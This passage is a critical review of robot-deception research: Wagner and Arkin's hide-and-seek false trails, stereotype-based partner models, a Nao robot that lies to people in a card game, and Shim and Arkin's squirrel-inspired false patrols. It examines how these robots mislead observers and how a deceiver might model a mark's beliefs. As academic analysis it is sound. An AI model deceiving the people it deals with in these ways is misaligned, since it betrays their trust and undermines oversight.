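The result is therefore statistically solid, but it is close to what can be calculated from the rules. A seeker with no sensors cannot notice any signal, so it searches at random and misses the hider two times in three. In the simulation, the hider succeeded against this type about 66% of the time. If all eight types are equally common and every signal that a seeker notices fools it, a hider that knows the seeker's sensors will succeed in 7/8 + (1/8 × 2/3) of the runs, or 96%. Wagner and Arkin observed 95%, which is within the margin of error of this maximum. By the same reasoning, a hider that chose one of the three signals blindly would succeed in about 83% of runs, somewhat more than the 78% they observed.

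Knowledge also helps only because the hider must choose which cues to fake. In the worked example of the Bayesian network, the robot faked heat, sound and tracks together. If the hider could do that in every run, it would fool any seeker with at least one sensor, and the questions would not help. A real robot may well be unable to fake everything at once, so the restriction is reasonable. But the size of the improvement from 78% to 95% depends on the number of cues and sensors in the game, so a designer can infer little from it about other settings.

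Seekers with one sensor were significantly easier to deceive than seekers with none (p < 0.01). Deception generally succeeded more often as the number of sensors increased, although the difference between one sensor and two was not significant.

This happens because the only evidence in the procedure is false. The seeker may perceive the hider's false signal, but it cannot detect the hider's real heat or motor noise. Outside the simulation, an infrared camera that could see a decoy heater on the right might also see the warm robot on the left. Extra sensors would then help the seeker notice that the cues conflict, which is one of the main reasons for having them.

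Wagner and Arkin anticipate the complaint that their result is trivial. They reply that it matters because it links theory of mind "conceptually and empirically" to success in deception.

The claim about theory of mind is somewhat overstated, because the hider learns only which sensors the seeker has. The partner model includes the seeker's utilities from the start, along with the assumption that the seeker will believe what it senses. Arkin, in *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, describes partner modelling more modestly as a "simplistic view (currently) of theory of mind". The simulation does support the narrower claim that a false signal works only on a seeker that can detect it.

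### Two robots and three coloured markers

The second experiment used physical robots to test whether the method would still work with imperfect movement and perception. Both players were Rovios, small wheeled robots made by the toy company WowWee, each with a webcam on a movable neck. There were again three hiding places, with blue, red and green markers along the paths to them. A robot driving past tended to knock some of the markers over, and the fallen markers took the place of muddy tracks.

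The hider first drove to each location ten times and recorded which markers it knocked over. The seeker separately did the same. The table shows how often each marker fell.

| Destination | Hider: blue | Hider: red | Hider: green | Seeker: blue | Seeker: red | Seeker: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Centre | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

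Each robot put its own figures into a Bayesian network like the one in the simulation, with markers in place of heat, sound and tracks. The hider used its network to work out which pattern of fallen markers would suggest each location, and the seeker used its own to work out where to look.

Wagner and Arkin illustrate the calculation with a pattern in which only the red marker has fallen. They present it as the hider's reasoning and give probabilities of 0.06 for the left, 0.94 for the centre and 0 for the right, but these figures don't follow from the hider's data. For each destination, the network multiplies the probabilities that the blue marker stays up, the red one falls and the green one stays up. It then scales the three destinations' products to add up to 1.

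| Destination | Product from hider's data | Probability | Product from seeker's data | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.100 | 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.030 | 0.06 |
| Centre | 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.000 | 0.85 | 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.450 | 0.94 |
| Right | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 | 0.06 | 1.0 × 0.0 × 0.8 = 0.000 | 0.00 |

The published probabilities match the seeker's data. The slip doesn't undermine the experiment, because when only the red marker is down, the centre is by far the most likely location in either set of figures. Knocking over that marker alone is therefore a good false signal for a hider on the left or right. The hider has no access to the seeker's data and assumes that the seeker will interpret the markers as it would itself. But the two robots had rather different experiences. For example, the hider knocked over the red marker on every trip to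 the centre, while the seeker did so on only half of its trips there. The deception could still work because both robots associated the same patterns with the same places.

To send a false signal, the hider drove towards the wrong location until it had passed the markers. It then changed course and went to its real hiding place, ideally without touching any more markers. The seeker used its camera to detect which coloured markers were still standing, calculated the most likely hiding place and went there.

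The deceiving robot learned which markers it knocks over on the way to each location. Its designers supplied the idea of driving to one place and hiding in another, and the rule for choosing which pattern of markers to knock over. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge this in the 2011 paper, where they say that how a deceiver learns to act deceitfully is an open question. Wagner later summarised the experiment more loosely, writing that one robot "learned to leave a false trail".

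The hider deceived the seeker into going to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials. The hider produced the wrong signal in 7 trials, including all 5 in which the deception failed. In two of the failures, the hider was trying to suggest the centre but missed the red marker and knocked nothing over. Based on the seeker's data, three standing markers most likely mean that the hider is on the right (about 53%), so it was presumably there. In the other three failures, the hider accidentally knocked over a marker that gave away its real position. In the remaining two trials with a wrong signal, the seeker still went to the wrong place.

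The misses at the centre show that ten practice runs give a robot little information about its own reliability. The hider had hit the red marker in all ten, so its network assigned a miss zero probability.

### Three baselines for the robot trials

Most of the coverage reported the 75% success rate without examining it. Discover's *A hide and seek playing robot learns how to lie* said that the hider fooled "the naive seeker three-quarters of the time". Georgia Tech's news release gave the same figure, and in it Wagner conceded that the results "weren't perfect". Neither account gives the rate at which the seeker would have failed by chance.

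A seeker that chose one of the three locations at random would miss the hider two times in three, or about 13 times in 20. The probability that it would miss at least 15 times is about 0.30. The overall count is therefore not good evidence that the false trail worked better than no trail.

The evidence looks stronger when the hider's driving errors are separated from the seeker's response. The hider produced the intended signal in 13 trials, and the seeker went to the wrong place in all 13. A seeker choosing at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of doing that. So the signals influenced the seeker, and the hider's difficulty in knocking over the right markers limited the success rate.

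Even this comparison is weaker evidence about deception than it seems, because the seeker's program always sent it to the location that the markers made most likely. A correctly laid false trail was therefore bound to mislead it unless its camera failed. The 13 successes show that the camera, the network and the driving worked together on real machines, but not how persuasive the false trail would be to an opponent that was free to ignore it.

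A third possible baseline, which favours Wagner and Arkin, is a hider that goes straight to its hiding place and leaves fallen markers for the seeker to follow. A robot that drives past markers can't avoid leaving some kind of trail. If each marker falls independently of the others, the hider's learning data imply that the seeker would have found it about 80% of the time on the left, 100% in the centre and 81% on the right, so the hider would have escaped about 13% of the time overall. Compared with that, 75% is a large improvement, even in only 20 trials.

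The appropriate baseline depends on the robot's alternatives. If it can reach its hiding place without leaving evidence, the experiment gives it little reason to lay a false trail. On soft ground, where it can't avoid leaving tracks, laying them in the wrong direction could help it a lot. Wagner and Arkin did not run either comparison, so the 13% figure is only an estimate from thirty practice drives.

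The rule that the seeker gets only one search also helps the hider. *Your Lying Cheating Robot Heart*, a post on the blog Quiet Babylon, observes that a false trail is a good strategy if the enemy has limited time and knows that the robot is there somewhere. If there is time to search all three places, a random seeker needs two searches on average to find the hider. A seeker that starts at the false location and then picks randomly between the other two needs 2.5. The false trail adds half a search on average, which may be valuable if help is on the way but is worth very little otherwise. If the soldiers didn't suspect that there was a robot on the base, muddy tracks could also alert them to it.

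Arkin thought that he and Wagner had stated their results modestly, and their paper does call the robot trials a "preliminary indication" that the techniques can produce deceptive behaviour. He contrasted this with the public reaction. *Time* magazine listed the deceitful robot among its top 50 inventions of 2010, while a writer at *New York* magazine accused the two men of "a stunning display of hubris". Both reactions seem excessive for an experiment with two toy robots and a result that chance could produce nearly a third of the time.

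### The problem of weak marks

Wagner and Arkin recognised that a high success rate in experiments like theirs might mean only that the experimenters had built a weak mark. Whether a deception succeeds depends on the mark as well as the deceiver, and the experimenters control both.

They took three precautions. First, they made every encounter a one-shot interaction, in which neither robot could use earlier games to revise its initial model of the other. They wanted to avoid a contest between two learning algorithms, which the better learner would win and which would reveal little about deception.

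Wagner and Arkin also used several types of seeker, so that no single strategy would always be best for the hider. They describe the types as having different strategies for selecting actions, but the ones they list differ only in their sensors. Seekers that hear and seekers that see both treat whatever they detect as true. The variety therefore tests whether the hider can pick a signal the seeker can detect, but not whether it can deceive a seeker that doubts what it detects. The robot experiment used only one type of seeker.

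Wagner and Arkin's third decision was not to use a control algorithm. They argue that the field was too new to have established measures, so even a statistically significant advantage over a control might show only that the control was weak. They add that they mainly wanted to use the algorithm to investigate deception, and that proving how well it could deceive was secondary.

The first half of that argument is unconvincing. Although beating a weak rival proves little, several simple controls had weaknesses anyone could have understood, such as a hider that left no signal, one that left an honest trail and one that chose its signal at random. Those three would have shown readers what the 75% meant. The second half is more persuasive for the simulation, where the hider that asked no questions served as a control for the hider that asked three. That comparison answers Wagner and Arkin's question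 about knowledge of the mark. The robot experiment has no equivalent control.

The one-shot rule keeps the experiment simple and fits some real situations fairly well, since soldiers overrunning a base may never have met such a robot before. But a seeker could see through this hider without learning from earlier games if it knew that the hider always points to a false location. It could then rule out that location and choose between the other two, finding the hider half the time instead of a third, so the hider would have done better to leave no signal.

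Other researchers have since dropped one or more of these restrictions. Ayub and colleagues studied repeated encounters, in which their algorithm deceived people more effectively than choosing between deceptive strategies at random. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), which cites Wagner and Arkin's paper, assumes that the observer learns.

Researchers still use hide-and-seek, now partly to study the seeker. Wagner and Arkin had pointed out that the game could help develop better seekers as well as better hiders. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the seeker is an autonomous robot, and one of the researchers steers the hider with a joystick. The seeker has the set of routes the hider might be following and must infer the actual one from what little it can see. This makes it a more demanding opponent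 than a Rovio that drives to wherever the fallen markers point.

To deceive such opponents, a robot would need to know much more about them than which sensors they carry. Arkin reached a similar conclusion in *Robots that Need to Mislead* (2012). He considered the hide-and-seek work a successful demonstration, but thought a robot would need far more sophisticated mental models of the mark to keep a deception going beyond a single encounter.

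## Learning a model of the partner and lying in words

In hide-and-seek, Wagner and Arkin gave the hider most of its partner model, and the hider filled in the rest by asking questions. A robot facing a stranger would have to build the model on its own. Wagner and Arkin's deception algorithm is based on a method that Wagner (2009) devised for robots that help people in *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction*.

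### The interact-and-update algorithm

The robot starts with whichever stored partner model best matches the features of the person in front of it. At first the only stored model is a copy of its self model, so it expects the person to have its own actions and preferences. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It combines the self model and the partner model into an outcome matrix.
2. It picks its own best action, and predicts what the partner will do and what each of them will get.
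3. It acts, then finds out what the partner did and what both outcomes were.
4. It corrects its mistakes. If the partner did something unexpected, the robot records the action and its outcome. If only an outcome was wrong, it changes that outcome.
5. It deletes actions that the partner hardly ever takes.

Wagner demonstrated one turn of this cycle with a real robot in a small maze, with mock disaster victims in one branch and a hazard in another. The robot did better if the victims survived, and they survived only if the robot and a person playing a firefighter worked on the same task. The robot assumed the firefighter shared its preference for victims, so it went to them first. The firefighter dealt with the hazard instead, and on the next round the robot went to the hazard too.

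Wagner measured accuracy by comparing the robot's model with the script the partner was following. He averaged the percentage of the robot's entries that were right and the percentage of the true entries the robot had found. He did this separately for actions and utilities, then averaged the two results. In simulations with 20 interactions, the models eventually became fully accurate when the partner's outcomes did not depend on what the robot did. Much of the improvement came after the eleventh interaction, when the algorithm removed rarely used actions.

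The measure counts a utility as correct if it is within 1 of the true value. In Wagner's example, a police officer has utilities of 1 for limiting access, 0 for directing traffic and −1 for searching for victims. A robot that recorded 0 for all three would be scored as correct on each, even though its model would not show which action the officer preferred.

Accuracy was much lower when the partner's outcomes did depend on the robot's choice. In a simulation with several types of partner, the utilities were only 63% accurate after 20 interactions. In another, with one type of partner in several environments, the figure was 64% according to the paper's text and 54% according to its chart. Accuracy fell because of a shortcut in the fourth step. When the partner does something new, the robot records one outcome for that action, as if the robot's own choice made no difference. For example, a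 robot found in area 1 would record that searching area 1 is worth 18 to the soldier wherever the robot hides. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's outcome depends on where the robot hides, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for deception. Wagner reports that machine learning can improve accuracy, but doesn't say by how much.

The partners in these simulations also never changed their preferences. When Wagner tried a partner that acted at random, the robot's list of the partner's actions was 68% accurate. He acknowledges that people sometimes randomise their actions in competitive games, and that the algorithm would have limited success when they do.

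The robot also got much of its information by asking the person, after each simulated interaction, what they had done and what outcome they had received. That is reasonable for a therapy robot checking whether an exercise hurts, one of the uses Wagner suggests, but an enemy soldier has no reason to answer, let alone honestly. The hide-and-seek experiments avoided this problem by allowing only one encounter, so they never used the updating part of the method.

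### Stereotypes as a first guess

A robot hiding from a soldier it has never met can't wait a dozen encounters to learn what he is like, so Wagner proposed that it use what it has learned about people it has already met. He outlined the idea in *Using Stereotypes to Understand One's Interactive Partner* (2010) and tested it most fully in *Robots that Stereotype* (2013).

The robot begins with a separate cluster for each person it has modelled. It merges clusters whose partner models have enough actions and utilities in common and stops when no two are close enough, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance. Each remaining cluster becomes a stereotype, a generalised partner model that keeps any action found in at least half of the cluster's members and averages their utilities. The robot then trains a decision tree, a series of questions about appearance, to predict which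 stereotype fits a new person.

Wagner tested this on 20 simulated partners of four types: firefighters, police officers, medics and ordinary citizens. A robot that started from scratch with each partner needed 10.2 interactions on average to build a model that was 80% accurate, while a robot that used stereotypes needed 4.45 (p < 0.01). The advantage appeared after about seven partners, once the robot had met enough of them to form a stereotype of each type.

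Wagner also used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in a game where it had to choose a tool to match the one its partner would pick. One person played all the partners, using Halloween costumes, wigs and false beards. When the robot relied only on the most informative feature, uniform colour, its success rate rose from 45% to 100% as it met more people of each type. The camera never misread uniform colour, and Wagner had tied it to each role in advance. In another set of experiments, the robot decided that a beard was the best sign of a firefighter, because every firefighter it had met happened to have one.

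Wagner's *Using Cluster-based Stereotyping to Foster Human-Robot Cooperation* (2012) studied what happens when someone doesn't fit the stereotype. The Nao played four games with each of 15 people dressed as firefighters, three of whom chose tools that firefighters don't use. It scored 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Its totals with these three were −4, −3 and −2, though the −3 must be an error, since four such scores can't add up to an odd number. The robot went back to choosing correctly as soon as it met an ordinary firefighter.

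Misfits do more lasting damage if the robot meets them early, as Wagner predicted in *The Impact of Stereotyping Errors on a Robot's Social Development* (2012). In simulation, when the second and third partners were misfits, the robot's success rate fell from 98% and was still only 64% with the fifteenth partner. When the twelfth and thirteenth were misfits, the rate recovered to 76% within two partners.

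These robots were helpers, so a mistake meant only the wrong tool. A deceiving robot could lose much more. Suppose a soldier puts on a rescue worker's jacket. The stereotype gives him a rescuer's utilities, so β comes out high and the test for deception returns false. The robot then has good reason to leave honest tracks to its hiding place. By the time it could correct the model, the soldier would have captured it.

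Wagner did not expect many misfits, since outliers are rare by definition. This assumption is fair for firefighters but poor for opponents, who could make themselves outliers just by wearing a costume if they knew how the robot judges people. An opponent who arranged to be one of the first people the robot met would do the most harm.

### Lies in a card game

Wagner later extended the framework from false trails to false statements. He defines a lie as a false statement made by someone who knows it is false. In his account, the ability to lie requires language and a desire to make false statements, and a deceptive lie also requires a conflict with the listener. He represents each kind of lie with its own outcome matrix. A polite lie benefits both people, a white lie benefits the listener and makes little difference to the liar, and a bluff benefits the liar and harms the listener.

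Like the calming lie to a disaster victim, a polite lie counts as deception on Bond and Robinson's definition but fails the conflict requirement.

Wagner tested the account with a card game. A Nao robot looks at a playing card, a person guesses whether it is red or black, and the robot announces the colour without showing the card. In the cooperative version, both get 10 points if the person believes the guess was right and −10 if not. In the competitive version, the person's points are the same but the robot's are reversed. Wagner also made the robot either egoistic, maximising its own points, or altruistic, maximising the person's.

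The robot compares the points that each announcement would bring and chooses the better one. Over 20 rounds in each condition, with the person guessing by coin toss, it always followed this rule. In the competitive game, the egoistic robot told the person they were wrong whenever they guessed correctly. In the other three conditions, the robot told the person they were right whenever they guessed wrong. Wagner's table of points appears to contain an error, because it shows the altruistic robot winning the competitive game when its lies should have given the person the points.

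Wagner concludes that lies can emerge without any explicit concept of lying. But the robot probably doesn't want to say false things. The points depend only on whether the announcement matches the guess, so the robot could make the same announcements with its camera covered. An altruistic robot says "red" to anyone who guesses red, which is a lie whenever the card is black. The robot is indifferent to the truth, which is a weaker condition than the one in Wagner's account.

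### When the listener can object

In a harder version of the game, the person could challenge the robot's announcement. The person always guessed correctly, so the robot had to choose between admitting that the guess was right and lying. People in a green doctor's uniform challenged with a probability of 20%, and those in an orange prisoner's uniform with a probability of 80%. The robot didn't know these probabilities at the start, but could learn them by clustering its partners and linking the clusters to shirt colour. It played six rounds with each of four people.

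| Robot | Lied to likely challengers | Lied to unlikely challengers | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned about each person and used stereotypes | 25% | 92% | −160 |
| Learned about each person only | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| Assumed a 50% chance of a challenge | 100% | 100% | −240 |

The ranking matches Wagner's prediction, but the evidence is weak. The totals fit a scoring system in which the robot loses 10 points for admitting a correct guess, gains 10 for an unchallenged lie and loses 30 for an exposed one. Under that system, the 60-point gap between the two learning robots could come from three exposed lies in place of admissions, and it was measured in a single run of 24 rounds.

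The same scoring makes the bottom row a weak control. Lying has a higher expected score than honesty if the chance of a challenge is below 50%, and a lower one if it is above. The control robot assumes exactly 50%, where the two are equal, so its constant lying probably reflects how the program breaks ties. A robot that always told the truth would also have finished on −240. One that knew both challenge rates from the start would have lied only to the doctors and finished on about −96 on average. The stereotyping robot's score was a little over halfway from −240 to −96.

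This experiment goes beyond hide-and-seek, where the Rovio seeker believed every marker, because the robot learned how likely a listener was to doubt it and lied less to those who doubted more. The robot also learned to treat people differently because of their clothes. Wagner says that using race to decide whom to rescue would clearly be wrong, but he sees no feasible alternative to categories for a robot that deals with many people.

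### What the robots worked out for themselves

Across these experiments, the robots' information came from four places.

| Information | Source |
|---|---|
| The robot's own actions, the card game's payoffs, the option of saying something false | The designer |
| A partner's age, height and sex, and in the 2009 simulations the partner's action and outcome | The partner, when asked |
| Uniform colour, card colour, the tool a partner chose | The camera |
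| Categories of people, what they look like, what they prefer, how often they challenge | Learning |

The robot learns a substantial part of the model, but none of that part concerns what people believe. In the card game, Wagner sets the payoffs on the assumption that an unchallenged announcement has convinced the listener. He also recognises that the robot did not discover that it could lie, and suggests that it might learn this by watching someone else lie and then adding false statements to its model of the game.

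More recent work on cooperative robots relies less on asking people for information. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build a structure that each sees from a different side, and the robot must infer the person's private target. For each possible target, a large language model generates actions the person might take. The robot compares these with the pieces the person has placed or removed and the messages they have sent, then gives more weight to the targets whose predicted actions fit best. Like Wagner's algorithm, this method predicts and then corrects, but it considers several possible targets at once and doesn't require anyone to report a utility. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) describes a general version of this approach, in which the robot treats a person's goals and beliefs as hidden variables and keeps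 estimating them from the person's actions.

A deceiver could use such methods to learn what a mark wants without questioning him. Learning what he believes about the robot would be harder. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) points out that the standard psychological test of false belief makes the child an uninvolved observer, who predicts where a character will look for an object. A deceiver's own tracks, however, change the beliefs it is trying to estimate. A mark who suspects the deception can also pretend to be fooled.

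Planners that hide a robot's destination have mostly assumed what the observer believes instead of learning it. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), for example, calculates the observer's beliefs by assuming that they expect the robot to take roughly the most efficient route to its goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) also uses a fixed observer model, but notes that a real observer may recognise a trick after seeing it several times. It recommends that the robot update its model of the observer and change tactics accordingly, for instance by heading towards an unexpected decoy goal or moving ambiguously.

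## False patrols, bluffing groups and herding teams

A robot can also deceive by following a fixed rule, without modeling its target. *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, a 2012 paper by Jaeeun Shim and Arkin, describes a robot that guards hidden supplies using a strategy taken from squirrels. Its main deception is to stop visiting its stores when a rival comes into view and visit empty places instead. Arkin and his colleagues also drew on mobbing birds and herding to study deception by whole groups.

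### Squirrels and their caches

*Baffling the Bandits* (Newman, 2008) explains that many squirrels, including red squirrels, keep their food in one central area and defend it aggressively. Eastern grey squirrels bury their nuts in scattered places and can't guard them all at once, so they need some other protection against thieves, including other squirrels. Steele and colleagues studied that protection in *Cache protection strategies of a scatter-hoarding rodent: do tree squirrels engage in behavioural deception?* (2008).

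Popular and robotics accounts of the squirrels' behaviour differ. According to Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels*, scientists from Wilkes University spent several years at sites in Connecticut and found that grey squirrels dig and cover fake cache holes to draw attention away from the holes that contain nuts. Shim and Arkin, who cite Steele and colleagues, describe deception after the food is buried. A squirrel normally checks its caches, but if a potential thief is nearby, it visits several empty cache sites instead. Once the thief has left, the squirrel moves its food if any is missing.

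The robot copies only part of the squirrel's false checking round. It doesn't fake burials, and its controller has no step for moving supplies after a theft. The robot misleads only by where it goes and how long it stops there, whereas a squirrel that digs a fake hole also leaves disturbed earth that a thief can inspect later. Because the adaptation is loose, the robot's performance is little evidence of how well the trick works for squirrels.

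### The controller

Shim and Arkin used a finite-state controller, which consists of a set of behaviours, called states, and triggers that switch the robot from one to another. They built it in MissionLab, the software that also ran the hide-and-seek simulation. The robot's behaviour has three main parts:

1. While caching, the robot wanders until it detects a yellow food item. It picks up the item, carries it to one of several caches and drops it there. It chooses the cache at random, with probabilities that the experimenters set in advance. It stops caching when any one cache holds enough items.
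2. On a true patrol, the robot travels between the caches and waits at each of them for a while.
3. On a false patrol, which begins when the robot detects a competitor, it travels between empty sites instead. It goes back to the true patrol when the competitor is out of sight.

On a true patrol, the chance of moving to a particular cache is that cache's share of the items in all the caches except the one where the robot is now:

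P(from i to j) = items in j / total items in every cache except i

In Shim and Arkin's example, the three caches contain 10, 1 and 1 items.

| Robot's position | Chance of going to cache 1 (10 items) | Chance of going to cache 2 (1 item) | Chance of going to cache 3 (1 item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Cache 1 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cache 2 | 10/11 | – | 1/11 |
| Cache 3 | 10/11 | 1/11 | – |

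A robot at the second cache ignores the item there, which leaves 11 items elsewhere, 10 of them in the first cache, so it goes to the first cache with probability 10/11, or about 0.91. *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, a 2014 report by Shim and Arkin on the same robot, misprints the formula. Its version leaves out the items at the destination instead of those at the current cache, which would make this probability 10/2, or 5.

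The robot waits at each cache for one second per item. It never visits the same cache twice in a row, so over a long patrol only about 48% of its visits are to the full cache. But it spends about 90% of its waiting time there, because each of those visits lasts ten seconds and each of the others lasts one. Anyone who timed the robot's stops could therefore work out which cache was full.

The competitor robot wanders around the map until it detects the squirrel robot, then times how long the squirrel robot stays in one place. If the stop lasts longer than a threshold that the experimenters set by hand, the competitor treats the place as a cache and goes there to steal. Otherwise, it goes back to wandering. A small enough cache is therefore safe from the competitor even without deception, because the squirrel robot never stays there long enough to reach the threshold.

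On a false patrol, the squirrel robot chooses each of the other empty sites with equal probability. Shim and Arkin would have preferred to base these probabilities on data from real squirrels, as their laboratory had done with wolves in a model of pack hunting, but no such data existed. They also had to change the waiting rule. At one second per item, the robot would spend no time at an empty site, and the competitor, which acts on the length of the stop, would never take the site for a cache. For the physical robots, Shim and Arkin chose a waiting time by experiment.

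### How much time the false patrol gains

The simulation had three caches and three empty sites. Shim and Arkin ran it 30 times with the false patrol and 30 times without it. The competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes (standard deviation 3.04) to find a real cache and start stealing when the robot used the false patrol, compared with 7.69 minutes (standard deviation 2.91) when it did not. The difference was significant (p = 0.0009).

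These figures are consistent with each other and imply that the false patrol delayed the theft by 2.7 minutes, or about 35%. The 95% confidence interval for the delay is roughly 1.2 to 4.2 minutes. Individual runs varied a lot. In the first ten runs of each condition, thefts began after 5.9 to 15 minutes with deception and 3.1 to 12 minutes without it.

The false patrol delays a theft but doesn't prevent it, partly because the robot starts deceiving only after it detects the competitor. A competitor that sees the robot first can time how long it stops at a real cache before the deception begins. A short delay could still be useful. Arkin imagined, for example, a robot guarding ammunition until reinforcements arrived.

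Arkin wrote that the deception worked "not surprisingly", and the comparison does make success likely. Without deception, the robot keeps waiting beside its largest store while the competitor watches and times it. With deception, it stops visiting the real caches and starts visiting empty ones, which in Bell and Whaley's terms both hides the true and shows the false. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. A robot that simply kept moving while the competitor was in sight would also have given it nothing to time, and might have delayed the theft nearly as much. Shim and Arkin didn't test such a robot, so it is unclear how much of the 2.7 minutes came from the false signal.

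### Trials with two physical robots

For the 2014 report, Shim and Arkin repeated the experiment with two Pioneer wheeled research robots. Blue baskets marked two real caches and yellow cones marked three empty sites. The experiment began with the supplies already cached. The laboratory had room for only two real caches, so the squirrel robot alternated between them and the patrol probabilities had no effect.

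In a preliminary test, an experimenter drove the competitor by remote control. The competitor carried an orange ball that the squirrel robot could detect with its 360-degree camera. When the squirrel robot detected the ball, it switched to visiting the empty sites, as the designers intended, and continued until the competitor left.

The competitor ran on its own program. An external camera tracked the squirrel robot, which carried light green cones, and alerted the competitor when the squirrel stayed in one place for more than three seconds. The competitor went to that place and looked for the blue that marked a real cache. If it found none, it resumed wandering. Shim and Arkin set time limits from one to ten minutes, ran each condition five times per limit, and counted the runs in which the competitor found a real cache.

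| Time limit (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful thefts with deception, out of 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 each |
| Successful thefts without deception, out of 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 each |

Shim and Arkin conclude that the robot's deception "works properly to protect the resources". That reading is generous, since the two conditions differ at only two of the ten time limits. If deception made no difference, a gap as large as the one at three minutes would occur about one time in six. Combining the three-minute and four-minute runs gives 5 thefts in 10 with deception and 10 in 10 without it, which would be significant (p = 0.03) if those two limits had been chosen before the results were known. The false patrol probably caused some delay, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the simulation.

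Shim and Arkin fit an exponential curve to each row and compare how quickly the curves approach five. The report appears to print the two equations in the wrong columns. It gives rates of −2.22 with deception and −1.10 without, which are the reciprocals of the exponents −0.45 and −0.9, but the equation with −0.9 appears under "with deception". Swapping the equations makes them fit the data and supports the conclusion that thefts built up more slowly when the robot deceived. The curves add no further evidence, though, because they only summarise two mostly identical rows.

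### A thief that knew the rule

Unlike Wagner and Arkin's hider, the squirrel robot has no partner model. Its designers decided in advance that anything orange was a thief, that thieves looked for long stops, and that the situation always warranted deception. The robot would therefore run the same false patrol for a friendly robot carrying an orange ball. Grey squirrels are more selective. They space their caches further apart and turn their backs when other squirrels are watching, but not when birds of the crow family are.

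The rule succeeds because the competitor is even simpler. According to IEEE Spectrum, the competitor's only information is that squirrel robots tend to visit caches. After finding an empty site, it starts wandering again, and nothing in its program stops it from being deceived by the same site again.

A thief that knew the rule could cross off every place the deceiver pointed to, as an informed seeker could in hide-and-seek. Suppose the thief knows where all six sites in the simulation are but not which hold the 12 items. If it raids one at random, it gets 2 items on average. If it first watches the robot visit the three empty sites, it can rule them out and get 4 on average.

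The competitor could do better still by staying out of sight and timing the squirrel robot's honest stops, since the longest would be at the fullest cache. In the laboratory, it could have avoided detection just by removing the orange ball, because the squirrel robot recognised its competitor only by colour.

The robot could protect itself against such a thief by visiting all six sites equally often, and waiting equally long at each, whenever a competitor was watching. Its stops would then reveal nothing, so both the naive thief and the informed one would have an even chance of picking a real cache. This patrol is better than the published rule against an informed thief but worse against a naive one, which the published rule sends to an empty site every time. To choose between the two patrols, the robot would need an estimate of how much the thief knew, which the fixed rule does not include.

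The fixed rule needs no information about the opponent except its colour, takes almost no computation, and lets a designer check in advance everything the robot might do. For a guard that meets each thief once, those advantages might outweigh the risk that somebody works out the rule. They would matter much less on a battlefield if the enemy had captured a robot and examined its program.

### Birds that pretend to be strong

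In *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and Its Role in Bio-inspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Davis and Arkin (2012) studied a bluff about strength instead of location. They simulated Arabian babblers, desert birds that many predators hunt. When a predator threatens them, babblers may gather and harass it, which biologists call mobbing. The commotion eventually makes the predator give up and leave, according to Georgia Tech's *Squirrels and Birds Inspire Researchers to Create Deceptive Robots* (2012).

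The theory behind the simulation concerns why animals believe each other's signals. Under Amotz and Avishag Zahavi's handicap principle, a signal is trustworthy if it is too risky or demanding to fake. For example, a strong bird can join a mob, approach a hawk and still escape if the hawk turns on it, but a weak bird probably can't, so joining should show that a bird is strong. The original version of the principle held that all signals must be honest if they are risky or demanding enough. Johnstone and Grafen argued in 1993 that a limited amount of bluffing can persist without making the system of signals collapse. Roughly, a predator can tolerate being fooled by a few weak birds if treating every mob as a bluff would be worse for it.

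Davis and Arkin applied this to a weak bird that has to decide whether to join. In their model, the predator flees if the mob is large enough to frustrate it sufficiently, and otherwise it attacks. Arkin reports three main results:

- Bluffing is the best strategy when the weak birds bring the mob up to the minimum size that drives the predator away. The predator then attacks nobody.
- When the mob is smaller than that, complete honesty gives the lowest death rate, because a weak bird that the predator attacks pays heavily for its bluff.
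- If bluffing costs less, some deception can reduce the death rate even when the predator does attack.

Because a mob needs a minimum size to drive off a predator, the same bluff can be very valuable, harmful or pointless, depending on how many others have joined. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hawk flees from six birds but attacks five. If five strong babblers are already mobbing it, one weak bird that joins them saves the whole group. If there are only three strong birds, two weak ones bring the mob to five, so the hawk still attacks and now has two easy targets. If there are six strong birds, the hawk leaves without any help from the weak ones.

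Deciding whether to bluff is harder than deciding whether to run a false patrol, because a weak robot in a group would need to know how many strong robots were present, how many other weak ones planned to bluff, and how large a group the enemy would avoid. An error of one in any of these numbers could expose it to an attack it can't survive.

It is also uncertain whether the weak babblers are bluffing at all. *Do Arabian babblers play mixed strategies in a “volunteer's dilemma”?* gives a different account of their calls. When a sentinel's alarm call warns of an approaching raptor, each bird can flee to shelter or expose itself and call towards the raptor. The call tells the raptor that the group has spotted it, and if enough birds call, the raptor is likely to give up because it has lost the advantage of surprise. A weak bird that calls is telling the truth, because it has seen the raptor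 just as well as a strong one has.

That study treats the birds' choice as a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everybody benefits if enough individuals take a risk but each would rather leave the risk to others. In the symmetric solution, every bird stays with the same probability. Like Davis and Arkin's model, the volunteer's dilemma depends on a group reaching a critical size, but it doesn't involve a false signal. The mobbing simulation is best read as an analysis of when a bluff would be worthwhile under its assumptions, and real birds may be doing something else.

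### Pushing and pulling a team of robots

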